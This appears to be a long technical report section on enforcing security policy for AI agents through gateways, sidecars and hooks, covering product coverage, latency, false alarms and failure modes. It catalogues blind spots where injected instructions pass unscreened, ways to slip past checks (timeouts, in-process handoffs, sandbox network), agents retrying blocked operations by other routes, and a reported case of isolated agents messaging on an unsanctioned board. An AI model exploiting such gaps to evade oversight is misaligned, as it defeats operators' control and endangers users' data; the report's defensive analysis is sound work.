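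If tuning thresholds alone closed most of the gap, an operator could keep one policy and adjust its thresholds. If including the user's request closed it, the priority would be to give every check that request. Choosing and maintaining different checks for each surface would be worth the extra work only if the third policy still performed better.

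## What can a shared gateway see, and what does it miss?

An operator can build the email policy's checks into each agent or route the traffic of many agents through a shared gateway, which lets one team maintain the rules for agents that other teams wrote. A gateway can check a message only if it receives the message in readable form and can identify the message's surface.

### How a gateway sorts traffic

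Messages don't come labelled "agent-to-agent", so a gateway has to work out the surface from four clues.

| Clue | What the gateway reads | Example from the email workflow | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | The address the message is going to | The mail tool has its own address | Several tools share one address |
| Protocol | The format and method of the message | A `tools/call` request marks step 7 as a tool call | An agent is on offer as an MCP tool |
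| Direction | Whether the message enters or leaves an agent | Step 1 enters the orchestrator | Step 6 leaves one agent and enters another |
| Identity | The sender's certificate or access token | The notification agent has its own certificate | Two agents share a credential |

The clues are most useful together. If the notification agent is exposed as an MCP tool, step 6 matches a tool call in both protocol and direction. Only the route shows that an agent will read the message, and only if someone has recorded that the address belongs to an agent.

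Reading the clues takes more work than it does for ordinary web traffic. Avlasov and Hughberg (2026), in *Envoy*, explain that a conventional proxy decides by the path and headers of a request and forwards the body unread. Agent protocols often put the tool or model name in the body. Envoy, an open-source proxy, therefore parses each message and passes the details to its access rules. One of their examples is an agent that sorts incoming GitHub issues:

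1. The agent connects with a certificate that contains its identity.
2. Envoy extracts the method and the tool name from the message.
3. A rule for that identity allows three tools that read issues and comments, and Envoy refuses calls to any other.

The July revision of MCP puts the tool's name in a header, but to apply a rule about an email's recipient, the gateway still has to read the body. The value may come at the end, so the gateway may have to hold the whole message in memory. Operators set a size limit to protect the gateway, and have to decide what happens to larger messages. According to agentgateway's *Release notes*, version 1.6 of this open-source gateway refuses MCP requests over its limit. Guan (2026), in *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway*, describes flaws, since fixed, in which the gateway's view of a request differed from what the tool received,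 or the gateway applied the wrong route's policy.

Once the gateway has identified a message, it looks up the policy for that kind of message. Posta's *MCP Guardrails with AARM and Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* shows how this works in agentgateway. The operator lists MCP methods and chooses for each whether a check runs on the request, the response or both. In Posta's example, tool calls are checked on both, while list requests are checked only on the response, where an outside policy server could remove a tool before the agent sees it. If several tool servers sit behind one address, the policy server receives the merged list once, as the agent will see it.

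Simple access rules don't need an outside server. Learn Cloud Native (2026) gives a one-line rule that allows only a tool named "echo". Like Uppala's proxy, the gateway applies the rule both to the list of tools and to each call.

### What the products check

The main products divide traffic in different ways.

| Product | Divides traffic by | User-to-agent | Agent-to-tool | Agent-to-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
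| Google Agent Gateway | Direction | Prompts and answers | Access, calls and results | Access and some messages |
| Microsoft Foundry | Step in the agent's loop | User input and final output | Tool calls and responses (preview) | No separate point |
| Agent Control Specification (Microsoft) | Step in the agent's loop | Input and output | Before and after each call | No separate point |
| MuleSoft Omni Gateway | Protocol | No separate list | Access and format | Format, personal data and, in A2A v1, harmful content |
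| agentgateway | Protocol | Guards on model calls | Access, calls and results | Routing and general access rules |

Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* describes two modes. Client-to-agent covers what enters an agent, and agent-to-anywhere covers what an agent sends to tools, models and other agents. These modes don't match the division into user-to-agent, agent-to-tool and agent-to-agent traffic. An agent's tool calls and its messages to other agents leave through the same gateway, and the overview's examples of "clients" include Claude Code and Cursor, which are themselves agents.

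The two modes also offer different checks. The gateway blocks every outgoing connection unless a policy allows that agent to reach that destination, which implements the email policy's "block everything else". Incoming traffic has no such access policies. An operator can screen it for injections and harmful content with Model Armor or apply rules written in plain language, but can't do both on the same incoming gateway. The gateway can extract details such as the tool's name and use them in access rules only for MCP. With A2A, access rules can therefore control whether the orchestrator may contact the notification agent, but not which of its skills the orchestrator may use.

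Even on a connection that the gateway handles, Model Armor reads only part of the traffic. Google Cloud publishes a list of what it screens and what passes unscreened:

| Traffic | Screened | Passes unscreened |
|---|---|---|
| User to agent | Streamed queries and answers, for agents built with Google's own development kit | Traffic of agents built with other kits |
| MCP | Tool calls and results, prompt templates, errors from tools | Lists of tools, resources, notifications, streamed traffic |
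| A2A | Ordinary messages in version 1, agent cards | Earlier versions, streamed messages, requests for a task's state, messages in the binary gRPC format |
| Calls to outside models | Requests and replies in OpenAI's format | Streamed replies, other formats |

Some of these gaps matter in the email workflow. If the database agent takes a while and the orchestrator collects the statistics with A2A's `GetTask` request, step 5 passes unscreened. The list of tools also passes unscreened, and a malicious server could plant instructions in a tool's description. This integration doesn't screen uploaded documents either. An operator who reads only that Agent Gateway supports MCP and A2A would probably not expect these gaps.

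Microsoft Foundry's guardrails have four intervention points, but Microsoft still lists two of them, tool calls and tool responses, as previews. The guardrails apply only to agents developed in Foundry's Agent Service, not to outside agents that an operator has registered with the platform.

An agent inherits its model's guardrail unless a developer assigns it one of its own, which completely replaces the model's. A developer who assigns a custom guardrail to add one check can therefore accidentally remove others. In Microsoft's example, the agent's guardrail checks user input and output for violence but has no such control for tools, so tool calls and responses are not scanned for it.

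The Agent Control Specification is an open standard for the same job inside any agent framework. Microsoft defines eight points:

- when the agent starts and when it shuts down
- when input arrives and before the final output leaves
- before and after each model call
- before and after each tool call

Each agent has its own eight points, so the orchestrator's request would presumably reach the database agent's checks as input, just as a user's message reaches the orchestrator's checks. The policy can treat the two messages differently only if the software running the agent reports the sender.

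MuleSoft's *Omni Gateway Agent Policies* has separate lists for A2A, A2A version 1, MCP and model calls. The MCP list covers access, format and how tools appear to the agent. Its only detector of personal data checks the answers people give when a tool server requests information. None of the listed MCP policies looks for injected instructions in tool results. Several of the model-call policies look for attacks or harmful content and could catch such instructions when the agent passes the result to its model, but only if model calls also go through the gateway. An operator can also write a custom policy to check tool results for injected instructions.

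A tool result can pass through agentgateway twice, first as the tool's reply and then as part of the next model call. The gateway's prompt guards apply to the model call. According to agentgateway's *Release notes* for version 1.5, guards skipped tool content by default. Only the guard based on text patterns let an operator choose whether it read the system prompt, messages, tool inputs or tool outputs.

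That default has apparently changed. Agent Security Index's *MCP gateways & scanners* (2026), a product directory, lists version 1.7.0, released on 27 October, as inspecting tool outputs by default. The one-line entry doesn't specify which guards this applies to. If they are still the pattern-based ones, they can find an API key in a database row, but not a paraphrased instruction. Liu's detectors raised many false alarms on harmless tool results, so an operator who upgrades should first test the new default on such results.

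### What stays out of sight

Some activity never reaches a gateway, and some reaches it in a form that it can't use.

| What happens | What the gateway sees | What could cover the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in one program hand work to each other | Nothing until the next model or tool call | A hook in the program |
| An agent writes to local memory | Nothing | A hook, or a memory service behind the gateway |
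| A model reasons about its next step | Only the text that the model's provider returns | Access to the model itself |
| An agent runs code in a sandbox | The request to run it and the result | Network limits on the sandbox |
| An outside agent does its work | The request and the reply | Narrow permissions for that agent |
| An agent connects directly to a tool | Nothing | Tools that refuse such connections |

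The first row can cover much of a multi-agent system. If all three agents in the email workflow run in one program, as they can with OpenAI's Agents SDK, steps 2, 5, 6 and 9 are function calls that don't go over the network.

Sending the model calls through the gateway recovers part of this. When the orchestrator hands the summary to the notification agent, the text appears in that agent's next model call, and the gateway can stop the call before the agent acts. But the handoff is one passage in a long prompt, and the three agents may share a credential, so the gateway can't reliably tell which of them wrote the passage or which is about to read it.

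Memory is a more serious gap, because text stored during one user's session can remain there until another user's session. If agents keep their memory in a service on the network, an operator can put that service behind the gateway like any other tool. A gateway can't inspect a model's reasoning, because the model's internal activations never cross the network.

A shared gateway can check only part of what code does. It can read a script in the request that starts it, but a short script can download and run a longer one. The gateway can't check what the script does inside the sandbox, because those actions produce no messages. If the script contacts a website, the traffic may bypass the gateway by leaving through the sandbox's own network connection.

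Encryption can also hide a message's contents from the gateway. To read an encrypted message, a gateway has to decrypt it and open a second encrypted connection to the destination. Otherwise it only forwards the bytes. In version 1.6, agentgateway can allow or refuse a connection it doesn't decrypt based on its address, port and host name, but not its contents.

Even if a gateway can read every call, it can't spot a harmful sequence of permitted calls unless they share an identifier. Google Cloud generates a trace ID for each request, passes it from service to service, and recommends using it to match up logs. A policy could use the same kind of identifier to group calls before deciding on the next one.

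### Closing the ways around it

A gateway can't enforce its policies if agents can bypass it. In Racioppi's design, agents connect to the proxy as if it were the tool server, and the proxy opens its own connection to the real server, which accepts only connections that use the proxy's certificate. If a hijacked notification agent found the mail tool's address and tried to connect directly, the mail tool would reject the connection, whatever the request.

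Whether an operator can force an agent's traffic through the gateway depends on the tool. A company can configure its own mail server to refuse connections from anything except the gateway, but it can't do that with a public website. For those destinations, the operator has to block the agent's machine from opening any outside connection except to the gateway. Google's product can route agent traffic through a company's private network, where existing rules on outside connections apply. Neither restriction affects tools that run inside the agent's own program, because the agent can call them without a network connection.

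An operator can also keep credentials away from the agent. Avlasov and Hughberg describe a proxy that adds the user's access token to a request after it has left the agent. This prevents the agent from leaking the token or using it elsewhere. It doesn't completely remove the risk of a compromised agent misusing the token, as they claim it does, because a hijacked agent can still send requests through the proxy, which will add the token to those too. In the attack by Naik and colleagues, the database agent needed only the user's permissions, not her password.

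Because of the lock, every request now reaches the mail tool from the gateway, so the tool can't distinguish the notification agent from the database agent unless the gateway passes on the original agent's identity. A tool that checks delegated authority needs both that identity and the user's. The lock also makes every tool depend on the gateway.

Even when the tools are locked, agents can still communicate through some other place that they can all write to. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board during the July attack on Hugging Face. A shared folder or an issue tracker could serve the same purpose, and every message would pass through the gateway as an ordinary tool call. The operator should therefore treat any place where one agent writes and another reads as a route between them.

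### Central gateway, sidecar or hook?

A sidecar is a proxy that runs beside a single agent and handles only that agent's traffic. A hook is a check that the agent's own runtime calls at set points. Envoy can serve as either a central gateway or a sidecar, while the Agent Control Specification uses hooks.

| | Central gateway | Sidecar | Hook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees | Network traffic of every agent routed through it | Network traffic of one agent | Whatever the runtime reports, including handoffs within the program |
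| Misses | Everything inside a program | The same, and other agents' traffic | Other programs, and anything the runtime omits |
| Knows the sender from | A certificate or token | Its position beside the agent | The runtime |
| Who could switch it off | The team that runs the gateway | Anyone who controls the agent's machine or network settings | The agent's developer, or an attacker who controls its program |
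| Work to add an agent | Change an address | Deploy another proxy | Connect the hooks to the agent's framework |

The choice is mainly between trust and visibility. Posta recommends keeping the session's history and enforcing policy outside the agent, because the agent is the component an attacker is most likely to control. A planted instruction that only influences the model can't switch off a hook, since the hook is ordinary code. But if the agent can run commands or edit files on its own machine, it may be able to switch the hook off.

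Hooks also depend on an accurate and complete report from the software that runs the agent. Under the Agent Control Specification, each check receives a snapshot of the agent's current state and keeps no record of earlier ones. Microsoft gives the example of a Slack token that is safe for posting a meeting summary but becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. The policy can block the post only if the snapshot records that the agent read the document. If a developer forgets to include earlier tool calls in the snapshot, the policy will allow the post even though it is working as written.

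But hooks are portable and have access to more information about the agent. In Microsoft's example, an email agent has a rule against sending to outside recipients, and the same policy file produces the same decision in a Python program and a Node program. A team can therefore change frameworks without rewriting its rules.

Posta combines the two approaches. agentgateway covers four of the eight points in the specification, before and after model calls and before and after tool calls. Hooks inside the agent cover the other four, which are startup, input, output and shutdown. A gateway in front of the agent could also check input and output, as Google's does, but startup and shutdown have no message for it to intercept.

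For the email workflow, a sensible division is to put the exact match on the recipient in a gateway that the mail tool requires, because no agent should be able to skip it. The contract checks on messages between agents belong in the gateway if the agents run as separate services and in hooks if they share a program. Both need the same record of the user's request. (Neither Posta nor Microsoft measures how much protection each placement adds, so this advice rests on what each can see rather than on tests.)

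### How the tool list changes the agent

A gateway also affects what the agent sees. If it combines tools from many servers, it can show the agent the full list or let the agent search it. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four gateways that show the full list (AgentCore, agentgateway, LiteLLM and Lunar MCPX) with three that make agents search or browse for tools (Enkrypt, Strata and Bifrost).

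The main experiments use 450 of the benchmark's 524 tasks, in customer management, finance and travel. A third of these are ordinary tasks, a third contain an attack in the user's prompt, and a third contain an indirect attack. Zheng and colleagues added up to 1,500 irrelevant tools, drawn from 11,118 real tool descriptions. Each figure below is an average over the gateways of one design.

| Model and agent software | Tool list | Tasks completed, no extra tools | Tasks completed, 1,500 extra tools | Indirect attacks that succeeded, no extra tools |
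|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, OpenAI Agents SDK | Full | 75.3% | 65.3% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenAI Agents SDK | Search | 47.5% | 42.0% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | Full | 86.7% | 80.7% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | Search | 71.8% | 68.0% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI Agents SDK | Full | 87.2% | 83.3% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI Agents SDK | Search | 85.1% | 85.6% | 30.9% |

GPT-5.1 did much worse when it had to search for its tools. It often skipped the search and called tools that didn't exist, and with Enkrypt and the OpenAI software it completed only 23.3% of ordinary tasks. The low attack rates in that setting don't show that it was safe, because an agent that can't find its tools can't carry out an attacker's instructions either.

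GPT-5.4 handled both designs well. Zheng and colleagues conclude that for stronger models, search overtakes the full list once there are many irrelevant tools. The evidence for this is weak, because the result only goes from a 2.1-point lead for the full list to a 2.3-point lead for search, and each gateway's rate comes from one run of 150 tasks, with a margin of error of about five points. The four gateways with full lists also differed from one another. With GPT-5.4 and 1,500 extra tools, Lunar MCPX lost 11.3 points and LiteLLM lost 4.6, while AgentCore and agentgateway lost nothing.

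The difference in token use is much clearer. With GPT-5.4 and the full list, the average rose from 8,300 tokens per turn with no extra tools to 233,300 with 1,500, about 150 tokens for each added tool. With search, it rose only from 9,100 to 12,600. Tasks took longer with search than with the full list when there were no extra tools (30.1 seconds compared with 20.8), but less time when there were 1,500 (38.7 seconds compared with 64.1).

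Offering search alongside the full list isn't enough. AgentCore offers both, and in three sets of 1,800 runs, the agents used the search tool in 11, 19 and 1 runs, respectively.

The security results depend on where the attack is. With GPT-5.4, attacks in the user's prompt succeeded about equally often with both designs, at 44.2% for the full list and 44.7% for search. Attacks in the data that tools work on also showed little difference. Search did better against malicious text in the tools themselves, because an agent doesn't read a poisoned tool's description unless it looks the tool up. These attacks succeeded in about 31% of cases with search and in 45% to 54% with the full list, depending on the number of extra tools.

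The rate for these attacks ranged from about 20% with Bifrost to 41% with Enkrypt, so search alone doesn't explain the improvement. Bifrost shows the agent shortened tool descriptions until the agent asks for the details, and the shortening happened to cut off the malicious text. An attacker who knew about this could put the malicious instruction at the start of the description.

Zheng and colleagues ran every gateway in its default configuration, so they tested how gateways present tools, not how well they enforce a policy. A filter based on the agent's role, like Uppala's, would have hidden many of the irrelevant tools from both kinds of agent. An operator should apply such a filter first and consider search if the remaining list is still long.

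Search can also hide the real tool call from other checks. With Strata, an agent runs every tool through one general tool, `execute_action`, and with Bifrost it submits Python code. A hook or sidecar between the agent and such a gateway would see the same tool name whether the agent was reading statistics or sending an email. A rule that depends on the tool's name has to run inside the gateway or behind it, where the actual call appears.

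## What do layers of checks at a gateway cost?

A gateway that enforces the email policy correctly still has drawbacks. Each check takes time, sometimes stops legitimate work and occasionally breaks, and someone has to keep its rules up to date.

### Delay by type of check

Checks in code are far faster than checks by a model. Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, measured both in a tool gateway built into the kernel (the most privileged part) of an experimental operating system. The gateway checks each tool call's format, the agent's trust level and call rate, and whether the call contains known attack phrases. It then runs a semantic check and applies 12 policy rules.

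The checks in code took between 0.02 and 7.5 microseconds each. Together, the checks and a log entry took an average of 11.3 microseconds over 64 harmless calls. The semantic check took 358 milliseconds, about 30,000 times as long. It prompts a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B, to judge whether the call is dangerous and compares the probabilities of two one-word answers without generating text. Llama Guard 3, which generates its verdict as text, took between 851 and 1,142 milliseconds on the same machine.

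That machine was a desktop computer running the models on its main processor, and a graphics processor would probably be much faster. But the 358 milliseconds makes Governed MCP look faster than it is, because Son measured it with standard software. On the experimental operating system, which reads a prompt one token at a time, the check averaged 2.6 seconds on another set of prompts.

Muruaga timed a more elaborate check written in code, which compares each action with the agent's delegated authority and the session's history. On an idle laptop, the check took a median of 0.05 milliseconds. The 99th percentile was 0.24 milliseconds, close to the 0.26 to 0.31 milliseconds that Liu's runtime added to a file copy. Muruaga's timing excludes the network and writing evidence to storage. Writing to storage can easily take longer than the check. Son estimates that saving each log entry permanently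 before continuing would add about a millisecond.

A gateway on a network also adds the time it takes to receive, read and forward a message. Brandner, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Application-Layer Policies in eBPF*, ran a test social network made of many small services, with the Envoy proxy between them and a single routing rule. At 1,500 requests a second, Envoy added 3.4 milliseconds to requests that otherwise took 3.7 milliseconds. Applying the rule took only 7% of the added time, while parsing messages took more than half. One request in this kind of application can pass through the proxy several times, so each pass probably adds less than 3.4 milliseconds.

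| What runs | Delay | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|
| All of Governed MCP's checks in code, with a log entry | 0.011 ms on average | 64 harmless calls, desktop, log kept in memory |
| Check of delegated authority and history | 0.05 ms median | Idle laptop, no network or storage |
| Envoy with one routing rule | 3.4 ms per request on average | Test social network, 1,500 requests a second |
| Semantic check with Qwen2.5-7B | 358 ms on average | 150 checks, desktop processor |
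| Semantic check with Llama Guard 3 | 851 to 1,142 ms on average | The same, with two compressed versions of the model |

Suppose a task has 20 steps and the gateway runs two checks at each step, one after the other. The 40 checks add 4 milliseconds in total if they are all code and take 0.1 milliseconds each, or 14.3 seconds if they are all semantic and take 358 milliseconds each. The agent's own model calls would take at least ten seconds at half a second each, so the semantic checks could more than double the time the task takes.

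An operator can therefore add checks in code almost freely, and should run them before any semantic check.

### Running fewer checks, or running them together

If the two semantic checks at each step run at the same time, each on its own hardware, the step waits only for the slower one, and the total falls from 14.3 to 7.2 seconds. Governed MCP runs one semantic check at a time, so it handles about 2.8 calls a second however many agents share it. If ten agents each submit a call at the same moment, the last one waits 3.6 seconds.

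A check can also run while the agent's model is working. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library describes checks that run before the model call, alongside it or on its output. A 358-millisecond check alongside a half-second model call adds no delay. If the check finds a problem, the operator has wasted a model call, which is a small loss as long as the gateway holds the agent's first tool call until the check finishes.

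Some checks have to run one at a time, such as Muruaga's check for forbidden combinations of actions. If two agents in the same session each request half of a forbidden pair at the same time, and the gateway checks each request against a history that doesn't yet include the other, both will pass. The gateway therefore has to decide on one action and record it before it considers the next. At 0.05 milliseconds per decision the wait hardly matters, but a semantic check in the same queue would hold up every agent in the session.

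Selective checking, such as MAS-Guard's exemption for read-only tools, saves more time. If only four of the 20 steps change anything and the operator runs both semantic checks only on those four, the delay falls to 2.9 seconds, even if the checks run one after the other. This is safe only if the labels are correct, since a tool wrongly marked read-only will skip the check every time.

Another option is to have a very small model screen everything and send only doubtful cases to a larger one. Son's results suggest that off-the-shelf small models would do this poorly. One with 135 million parameters blocked only about 13% of the harmful requests in a standard test, so it would let most attacks through. Another, with 500 million, wrongly refused about 70% of safe prompts, so it would send most safe traffic to the larger model and save little time. Son suggests training the small model on the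 larger one's judgements but hasn't tested this.

An operator can also limit how much text a check processes. MAS-Guard sets a maximum prompt length for each local check. When the text is too long, MAS-Guard first drops older messages and then cuts the middle out of long passages. The limits are high, at 100,000 tokens or more, but an instruction in the middle of a very long tool result could still be cut and go unchecked.

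### Streamed answers

Streaming makes an agent feel fast because the user starts reading before the model has finished writing. A check that needs the whole answer removes this advantage. If a model takes ten seconds to write a 500-token answer and the check takes about 0.4 seconds, the user sees nothing for about 10.4 seconds instead of seeing the first words almost immediately.

The gateway could instead release the answer in blocks of 100 tokens and check each block first. The user would see the first block after about 2.4 seconds. But a check that reads each block separately can miss a disclosure that starts in one block and ends in the next. If the check rereads the answer from the beginning each time, it reads 1,500 tokens in total instead of 500 and has five chances to raise a false alarm instead of one.

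Some applications show the text immediately and withdraw it if a check fails. This may be acceptable for an answer that strays off topic, but it doesn't protect a salary or a medical record, because the user may have already read it.

Streaming matters much less between agents and tools. A mail tool can't send half an email, so little is lost if the gateway holds a tool call until it's complete. Where a product passes streamed messages unscreened, as Google Cloud's Model Armor does for A2A, the operator could turn off streaming between agents and keep it for users.

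### How false alarms add up

A false positive rate that looks low for one check can be high for a whole task. If a check wrongly flags a share f of clean messages, it lets a clean message through with probability 1 − f. A clean task with n checks gets past all of them with probability (1 − f)^n, provided that the errors are independent. The share of clean tasks with at least one false alarm is therefore:

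1 − (1 − f)^n

The email workflow has ten messages, so three checks on each would make 30 checks.

| False positive rate of each check | 10 checks | 30 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 26.0% | 63.4% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% |

An operator can also work backwards from the number of interruptions that users will tolerate. To interrupt no more than 5% of clean tasks with 30 checks, each check needs a false positive rate of about 0.17% or less. Even if a check raises no false alarms in testing, the operator has to run it on about 1,750 harmless messages to be 95% confident that its rate is below 0.17%.

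Governed MCP is far from that level. In Son's test, it blocked nine of 64 harmless calls (14%). At that rate, it would interrupt about 95% of tasks with 20 tool calls. Son chose the test calls to cover sensitive areas such as files and network access, so it would presumably block a smaller share of everyday calls.

Judging by Son's figures, those nine false alarms came from the rules rather than the semantic check. With the semantic check switched off, the gateway caught only 10 of the 37 dangerous calls, and its F1 score fell from 78.9 to 35.7. That score implies nine false alarms, the same number as with the check on. Checks in code can make the same mistake every time, so an operator should measure their false positives too.

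### What correlation changes

Errors in a real system are rarely independent. If one check wrongly flags a message about computer security, other checks that read the same text probably will too. If each of n checks wrongly flags a share f of tasks, the share of tasks interrupted is between f and nf, however correlated the errors are. With 30 checks at 1% each, the lower limit is 1%, when all the false alarms fall in the same tasks, and the upper limit is 30%, when no task has more than one. Independent errors would interrupt 26% of tasks, which is close to the upper limit.

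Correlation concentrates the same number of false alarms in fewer tasks, though, which can be worse for the people who do those tasks. Suppose 5% of tasks involve security text, and each check wrongly flags 20% of the messages in those tasks and none elsewhere. If the mix of messages is the same for every check, the average false positive rate is still 1%. With 30 checks, only about 5% of all tasks have a false alarm, but that includes 99.9% of the security team's tasks. The security team could hardly use the system, even though the company-wide average would look good.

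The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds. By default, OpenAI's Guardrails library rejects a flagged tool call or result but lets the agent continue and explain the problem to the user. A stricter setting stops the run. An operator with 30 checks should reserve the stricter setting for those that are almost never wrong.

### Layers that miss the same attacks

People usually justify extra layers by multiplying their miss rates. If two checks each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 1%. The general rule is:

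P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If the first check misses 10% of attacks and the second catches only half of those, the two together miss 5%. If the second is the same classifier run on the same text, it misses everything the first one missed, so the total stays at 10% while the delay doubles.

Kachuee and colleagues found a milder version of this. Without a guardrail, 23.1% of the AgentLeak attacks on GPT-5.6-Terra succeeded. MAS-Guard's local checks alone reduced this to 10.2%, and its semantic system checks alone to 5.7%. If the two layers had missed attacks independently, the rate with both would have been 23.1% × (10.2 / 23.1) × (5.7 / 23.1), or 2.5%. The measured rate was 4.4%, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. It may be higher than 2.5% partly because MAS-Guard uses one model, Gemma-4-26B, for its semantic checks.

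In Governed MCP, the search for known attack phrases did not increase the number of dangerous calls caught when the semantic check was on. The gateway caught 30 with the phrase search and 31 without it. That one-call difference is probably a quirk of the test, since a filter that can only block calls shouldn't make the gateway catch fewer. With the semantic check off, the phrase search raised the number caught from nine to ten. The phrase search is still worth keeping because it takes 7.5 microseconds and can stop a crude attack before the slow semantic check starts.

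Attackers make the overlap worse, because a wording that gets past one classifier gets past every layer that uses the same classifier. A better second layer relies on different evidence, as the email policy's exact match on the recipient does.

### When a check breaks

A check fails open if traffic continues when the check breaks or times out, and fails closed if traffic stops.

OpenAI's Guardrails library fails open by default, which OpenAI calls "fail-safe mode". If a guardrail can't run, the library reports that it found no violation and the application continues. OpenAI's example of such an error is an invalid model name, which would persist until someone corrected it. A typo in the configuration could therefore leave a guardrail off for every message, with results that look the same as a clean record. In strict mode, the library raises an error instead, and operators should use that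 mode at least in testing.

MAS-Guard looks up every configured classifier before it starts, which should catch some mistakes of this kind. But it also lets a message through when checks run past an optional deadline, after cancelling the unfinished checks and recording the timeout. An attacker might therefore get a message past a check by slowing it down, perhaps with a very long document. The operator should make sure that a block from a fast rule still counts when a slower check times out.

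Governed MCP fails closed. If its semantic model is unavailable, the gateway denies every tool call on the system, even a simple file listing that the rules alone could have cleared. Muruaga's gate also denies an action if the agent's authority is missing or can't be verified, or if the evidence store is unreachable, so a logging failure stops the agents too.

Timeouts add up the same way false alarms do. If each check independently times out once in 1,000 runs, about 3.9% of tasks with 40 checks have at least one timeout. When a check times out, the gateway either lets the message through unchecked (failing open) or stops the task (failing closed).

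Using one setting for the whole gateway would be a mistake, because an unchecked message does more harm in some places than in others. No experiment compares the options, so the table below is based on what could happen if a bad message got through.

| Traffic | Check that has failed | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | Login | Fail closed |
| User's message | Topic or injection | Fail open if the checks on tool calls still work |
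| Answer to the user | Leaks | Fail closed where the agent can read private data |
| Tool list | Filter by role | Fail closed, or use the last approved list |
| Tool call that only reads | Semantic check | Fail open if the rules on access still work |
| Tool call that sends, pays or deletes | Any | Fail closed, or ask a person |
| Tool result | Injection | Deliver it marked as untrusted, and hold later actions for approval |
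| Message between agents | Delegated authority | Fail closed |
| Message between agents | Topic | Fail open if the receiver's tool calls still get checked |

Most of the "fail open" entries depend on another check still working. If one classifier serves all the surfaces and it fails, those other checks fail with it, and the gateway should stop consequential actions until the classifier works again.

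Failing closed has a side effect with agents that it doesn't have with ordinary software. Errico and colleagues warn that an agent may keep trying a blocked operation by other paths. During an outage, the agent could look for a tool that bypasses the gateway, and its repeated attempts would add to the queue. The gateway should therefore return a message that the service is unavailable and the agent should stop, and the application should limit retries in code.

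### When the gateway breaks or an attacker takes it over

Errico and colleagues recommend a gateway because it provides a single enforcement point, but this also makes it a single point of failure. If the mail tool accepts connections only from the gateway, no setting can make the system fail open when the gateway is down. An emergency bypass would restore email, but it would also give attackers a reason to cause an outage.

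The services that support the gateway also add downtime. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If every action needed a gateway, a policy server, a classifier and an evidence store, and each also worked 99.9% of the time and failed independently, then for about 35 hours a year at least one of them would be down.

Running several copies of the gateway helps, but only if they share their records. If an agent may send ten emails a day and two copies keep separate counts, it can send 20. Single-use approvals have the same problem. Liu's runtime prevents a second use within one running program, but doesn't extend that guarantee across several machines or through a crash. Rules about combinations of actions also need one shared history. The operator has to keep all this information in a common store, which adds delay and can itself fail.

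A compromised gateway is worse than a broken one because it may hold access tokens for every user and tool, and it can read and alter the messages it decrypts. Its logs may also contain the private data that the policy is supposed to protect. Muruaga's guarantees don't apply in this case, because they assume that an attacker can't compromise the gateway, the keys or the evidence store.

Two cases that Errico and colleagues cite suggest how a gateway could itself create security risks. A bug in Asana's MCP service exposed data across customers' instances. A flaw in mcp-remote, a package with more than 437,000 downloads that connects to remote tool servers, could let a malicious server run code on the machine that connected to it. Neither was a guardrail gateway, but a gateway also serves many users from one place and connects to servers its operator doesn't control.

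An attacker could also exploit the semantic check. Son acknowledges that Governed MCP loads the model for this check from a file without verifying a signature, so anyone who could replace the file could install a model that approves every call. The gateway would still appear to work because it would continue to check and log each call.

An operator can limit the damage from a compromised gateway by issuing it tokens that expire quickly and work only for the current task. Separate gateways for payments and for ordinary reading would keep one compromise from reaching everything. The logs should go to a store that the gateway can add to but can't edit.

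Chained logs offer some protection against tampering. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so changing or removing an entry in the middle breaks the chain. But as Muruaga points out, an attacker can still cut off the end of the log without breaking the chain. To detect this, the operator has to publish the latest fingerprint somewhere else at regular intervals.

### Who looks after the rules

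According to Kachuee and colleagues, developers must own, review and maintain the policies in a real system. With a shared gateway, no team knows enough to do this alone. The team that runs the gateway can't know whether a new agent needs salary data, and the team that builds the agent has an incentive to say it does.

| Rules | Natural owner | What puts them out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, secrets and logging | The team that runs the gateway | A new login system or a new form of access key |
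| Records and fields that agents may read | The owner of the data | A new field or a change in who may see it |
| Roles, routes and forbidden combinations | The team that builds the application, with a security reviewer | A new tool or agent |
| Detector thresholds | The gateway team, with samples from each application | A new detector, agent model or kind of document |

Rules become outdated as the system around them changes, and a single gap can let many attacks succeed. When Muruaga removed one forbidden pair of actions from the rules for InjecAgent, the success rate of data theft rose from zero to 39.9%.

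Labels can also be wrong. In another benchmark, a classifier based on the type of attack labelled two data-export tools "write" instead of "send outside". The rule against reading data and then sending it outside therefore didn't apply to them, and 30% of one group of attacks got through, even though the rule and the code that enforced it were correct. An operator who adds a tool should have someone other than the tool's developer check its label.

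Muruaga proposes measuring coverage as the share of listed prohibited outcomes that the rules prevent. This helps find listed outcomes that have no rule, but it can't find outcomes that nobody listed. The rules for AgentDojo's office tasks had 100% coverage, yet four attacks deleted files because no rule forbade reading a file and then deleting one.

The number of rules can stay small. The four AgentDojo settings had between 11 and 32 tools each, but needed only three to seven forbidden pairs and two to eight longer forbidden sequences. New tools usually need a label rather than a new rule.

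### Logging decisions before enforcing them

An operator can find many of these problems before they stop anyone's work by logging what a new rule would have done, as MAS-Guard's shadow mode does. The operator also doesn't have to guess how errors correlate, because the log shows how many clean tasks had at least one flag. Comparing that result across teams would reveal the security team's problem in the earlier example. Since real attacks are usually rare, most flags in the log will probably be false, and a reviewer can check a sample of them.

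In shadow mode, only the first flag in each task reliably indicates what enforcement would do, because the task continues after the flag, whereas a real block would have changed everything that followed. The operator also can't tell from the log whether an agent would have recovered from the block, or which attacks every check missed. To estimate the misses, the operator has to send test attacks through the system.

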